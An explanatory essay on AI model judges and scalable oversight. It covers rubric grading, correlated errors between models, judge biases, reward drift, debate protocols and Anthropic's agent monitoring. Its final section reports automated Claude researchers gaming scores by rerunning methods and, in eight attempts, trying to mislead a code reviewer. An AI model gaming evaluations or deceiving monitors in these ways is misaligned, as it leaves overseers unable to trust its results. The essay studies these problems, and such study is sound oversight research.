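Expert reviewers can read only a fraction of what AI systems now produce, so developers often have a second AI model do the reading. A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. To grade answers to medical questions, a developer might proceed like this:

1. Doctors write a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about sudden chest pain, the rubric might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and take away 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies.
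2. A program puts the question, the answer and the rubric into a prompt, with instructions for applying the rubric.
3. The judge goes through the criteria and writes whether the answer meets each one, usually with a short reason.
4. Ordinary code adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. An answer that mentions the ambulance and the start of the pain, but recommends a drug without asking about allergies, gets 7 points out of 15, or 47%.
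5. Doctors grade a sample of the same answers themselves, and the developer compares their grades with the judge's. If they differ too much, the developer rewrites the rubric or changes the judge.

Other judges only pass or fail an answer, or pick the better of two.

In step 5, the developer needs to know what share of the wrong answers the judge accepted, because its overall agreement with the doctors can be misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with the doctors 90% of the time, even though it accepts all 10 wrong ones.

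Sometimes a developer can check a judge against an automatic record instead of people's judgements. Anthropic had a model read transcripts of programming sessions and label each one's purpose. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code, the company's logs showed that code had changed. This is good evidence that the label is right when the model applies it, but it doesn't show how many such sessions the model missed.

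### Agreement with experts

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, works much like the example above. Doctors wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met. OpenAI compared those decisions with doctors' decisions on the same criteria, using a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average doctor in five of seven subject areas.

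For GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets without knowing who had made them. An automated judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the judge came fairly close to the experts, although OpenAI still considered it less reliable.

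These figures suggest that model judges are reasonable substitutes for a single hurried expert. But as with conference reviewers, judges can agree and still be wrong, and a model that matches experts on average may miss the few errors that would do the most harm.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

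| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Random guessing is a low standard, because many exam questions include a tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. So the table doesn't show that the models share training data or anything else in particular. But the reason they agree doesn't matter to someone who wants to use one model to check another.

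More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from the same developer agree more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace.

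Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They adjusted for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. In its basic form, their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options, they should both be right on 81% and share a wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 complete agreement.

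A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to match the producer's. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half of the questions the producer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the producer's wrong answers. A better judge might be wrong on only 30% of the questions the producer gets wrong, but match the producer on 74% of those. It would accept about 22% of the producer's wrong answers, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the drop to 18% it would achieve if its mistakes still matched 60% of the time.

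*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both effects in one number. It calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all comparisons in which at least one of them is wrong. The results ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% for four pairs of models on a set of hard science questions. They can't be compared directly with the 60% on Helm, which leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. The range is wide enough to justify testing several possible judges before choosing one.

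Adding more models doesn't help with questions that mislead all of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of about 12,000. On six questions, 36 of the models gave the same wrong answer, and on one more, all 37 did, so even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that an answer is right.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' errors correlated with one another at about r = 0.65, so a second judge might add little. If each judge passes 5% of wrong outputs, then by the earlier formula for two checks, f² + rf(1 − f), both pass 3.3%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were unrelated. In the earlier example, confidence rises from 89% after one judge's approval to only 92% after both approve.

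This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because errors in ratings tend to be more strongly correlated than rare mistakes in pass-or-fail verdicts. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also be cases where the researchers' ratings were unusual. But a simulation of hiring led to a similar conclusion. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. The models' judgements were evidently not independent, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, which was the same at every firm.

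### Biases, and what happens when a model trains on them

Kim and colleagues found that when a judge model used its own answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own was wrong. This is a problem for using current models to check future ones.

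AI judges also have biases unrelated to their knowledge of the subject. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order. The model gave the same verdict both times in only about 65% of cases. A developer can reduce this problem by asking in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie.

The length of an answer also affects how AI models judge it. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues reported that a model won 23% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent when told to be concise and 64% when told to be detailed. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%. The same year, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own summaries above other models', even when people considered them equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

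Newer judges may have weaker biases. Kim and colleagues advise using known answers to measure each judge's error on each model separately, since a judge may score one model accurately but overrate another.

A small bias in a judge can have a large effect when a model is trained to score well with that judge. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues studied training with reward models and found that much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training with a reward model.

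Rubrics limit this drift by giving the judge specific criteria, but a producer can also learn to exploit what a rubric leaves out. The chest-pain rubric has no criterion for invented facts, so an answer that mentions the ambulance and the start of the pain gets full marks even if the rest is made up. Adding criteria closes only the gaps that somebody has noticed. A developer can also keep a second judge, or a sample of expert grades, out of the training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the others stay flat, the producer is probably learning what raises that judge's scores rather than how to give better answers. The language-model judge that Arunkumar and colleagues tested did no measurable harm, so drift isn't inevitable, but nobody can rule it out from the training judge's scores alone.

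### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Two models defend different answers to a question and take turns making short arguments. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then picks a winner. Training rewards only the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Chess shows why this might work. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win within 20 moves, and the judge knows only the rules. If Black has 30 possible replies to each move, a complete proof has to cover up to 30²⁰ lines of play, far too many to read. Instead, the debaters can play the game. If both play perfectly, White wins within 20 moves exactly when the claim is true, and the judge has to follow at most 20 moves by each side and recognise checkmate.

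Irving and colleagues stated this as a result in complexity theory. A judge limited to quick calculations, with help from a single model, can verify answers to problems in NP, because one piece of evidence is enough. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

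The result assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, that the judge never misjudges the last simple point in dispute, and that the question is precise enough to have such a point. Real debaters miss things, and two copies of the same model may miss the same error, so that neither points it out to the judge.

Even a debater that knows an argument is wrong may be unable to show where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Its honest opponent knows from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but doesn't know its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the numbers that could be the smallest factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it would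 amount to factoring the number, which is practically impossible. If the debate has time to examine only one range, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one.

In this case, the honest debater could explain the primality test to the judge instead. A long argument about whether a new drug is safe may have no such shortcut. If the honest side must then find the flaw, it could lose most of the time even though it is right.

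Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as a solution. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then says which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues in the same way on one of the smaller claims until it reaches something the judge can check. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the false claim.

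For the 600-digit number, the estimator might give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know which range contains a factor either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the 1,000 estimates are treated as independent, they multiply to only a 37% chance that the number is prime, so the claim isn't established. But if each estimate were 99.99%, a difference too small for anyone to justify, the result would be 90% and the conclusion would change.

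Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Under this requirement, an honest prover can't win when defending some true claims, because the only known argument for them is a long series of steps that must all be correct. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

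Most experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. In the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels came from two competing debaters, its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% for random pixels. Later studies used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't:

| Study | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
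|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023 (human debaters) | People | 84% | 74% with a single adviser who might be dishonest |
| Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024 (AI debaters) | People | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024 (AI debaters) | AI models | 76% | 48% with no help |

Much of the gain in these studies comes from quotations, since the debaters can show the judge parts of a text that it otherwise wouldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on subjects such as mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text and their only advantage was being more capable than the judge. Debate still did better than a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer, but the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. The same year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates,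 and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested disputed claims about COVID-19 and found that people judged them about 10% more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

These results are encouraging, but a judge with 88% accuracy still gets about one question in eight wrong. The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater who can quote the decisive passage from a story can easily find the flaw.

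### Anthropic's index of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has used its own models to measure how much of its AI research those models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the starting point as less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives it as 1% in March.

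The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Using an outside scale makes it harder for Anthropic to define "leads" to suit itself. But the evidence is Slack messages and other internal documents, and Anthropic's models do the rating.

Several things could distort the result without any dishonesty. If AI agents write more of the messages, the records may describe their work in more detail than people's work. A judge that favours text like its own may also rate the agents' work more highly. The increase since February is probably too large for these effects to explain all of it, but they could affect the 26% figure.

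Outsiders with access could check the index with fairly little effort. They could estimate the true share to within about 6 percentage points by rating a random sample of 200 pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor the index and the company's other measurements.

Those measurements cover oversight of about 30,000 AI agents that work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, an automated monitor screens every action and in August blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The low rate of blocked actions could mean the agents behave well or the monitor misses many violations. One way to find out is to plant known violations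 and count how many the monitor catches.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of this was due to AI. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the increase.

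This supports the general claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it doesn't check the 26% figure. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, so the outside assessment may depend partly on model judges.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would have helped competitors go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement instead of the evidence. METR has been willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately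 support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

### The automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme published a study in which Claude did the research as well as much of the checking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave copies of Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. For each behaviour, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt went like this:

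1. Claude proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the results.
2. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A further monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions Claude never saw, and returned a score.

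For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, counts as 0.75. The researchers combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark got zero overall. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a single weak test. When Claude optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

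For each of the ten behaviours, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that Claude had never been told about. These results are the study's best check on its own models' judgement, because outside researchers created most of the benchmarks, and some of the benchmarks score answers by fixed rules. However, Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and some use language models to grade answers.

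A further test used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. This is useful evidence because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. However, a flaw that Claude models tend to overlook could get past the researcher, the code monitor and the Petri judge.

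The search for cheating has the same weakness. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, Claude had rerun the same method to get a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best. But 2.4% is only the rate that Claude detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

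The check for side effects was also fairly weak. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of general ability fell by a clear margin, which was roughly 11 to 13 points on the test of following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered the score on that test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Each drop could be chance, but ten drops out of ten would be unlikely if the methods had no real effect. The probability would be about 1 in 1,000 if the results were independent, which they aren't entirely, because some methods started from the same model.

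In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that Claude achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If luck alone moved scores by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain a gap of 65 points, but the chance to try repeatedly may explain much of it. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

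Outsiders can repeat the main experiments, because the small models and most of the benchmarks are public. They can't repeat the study's last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. Here Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the score was no longer a separate test of whether the improvement was real.
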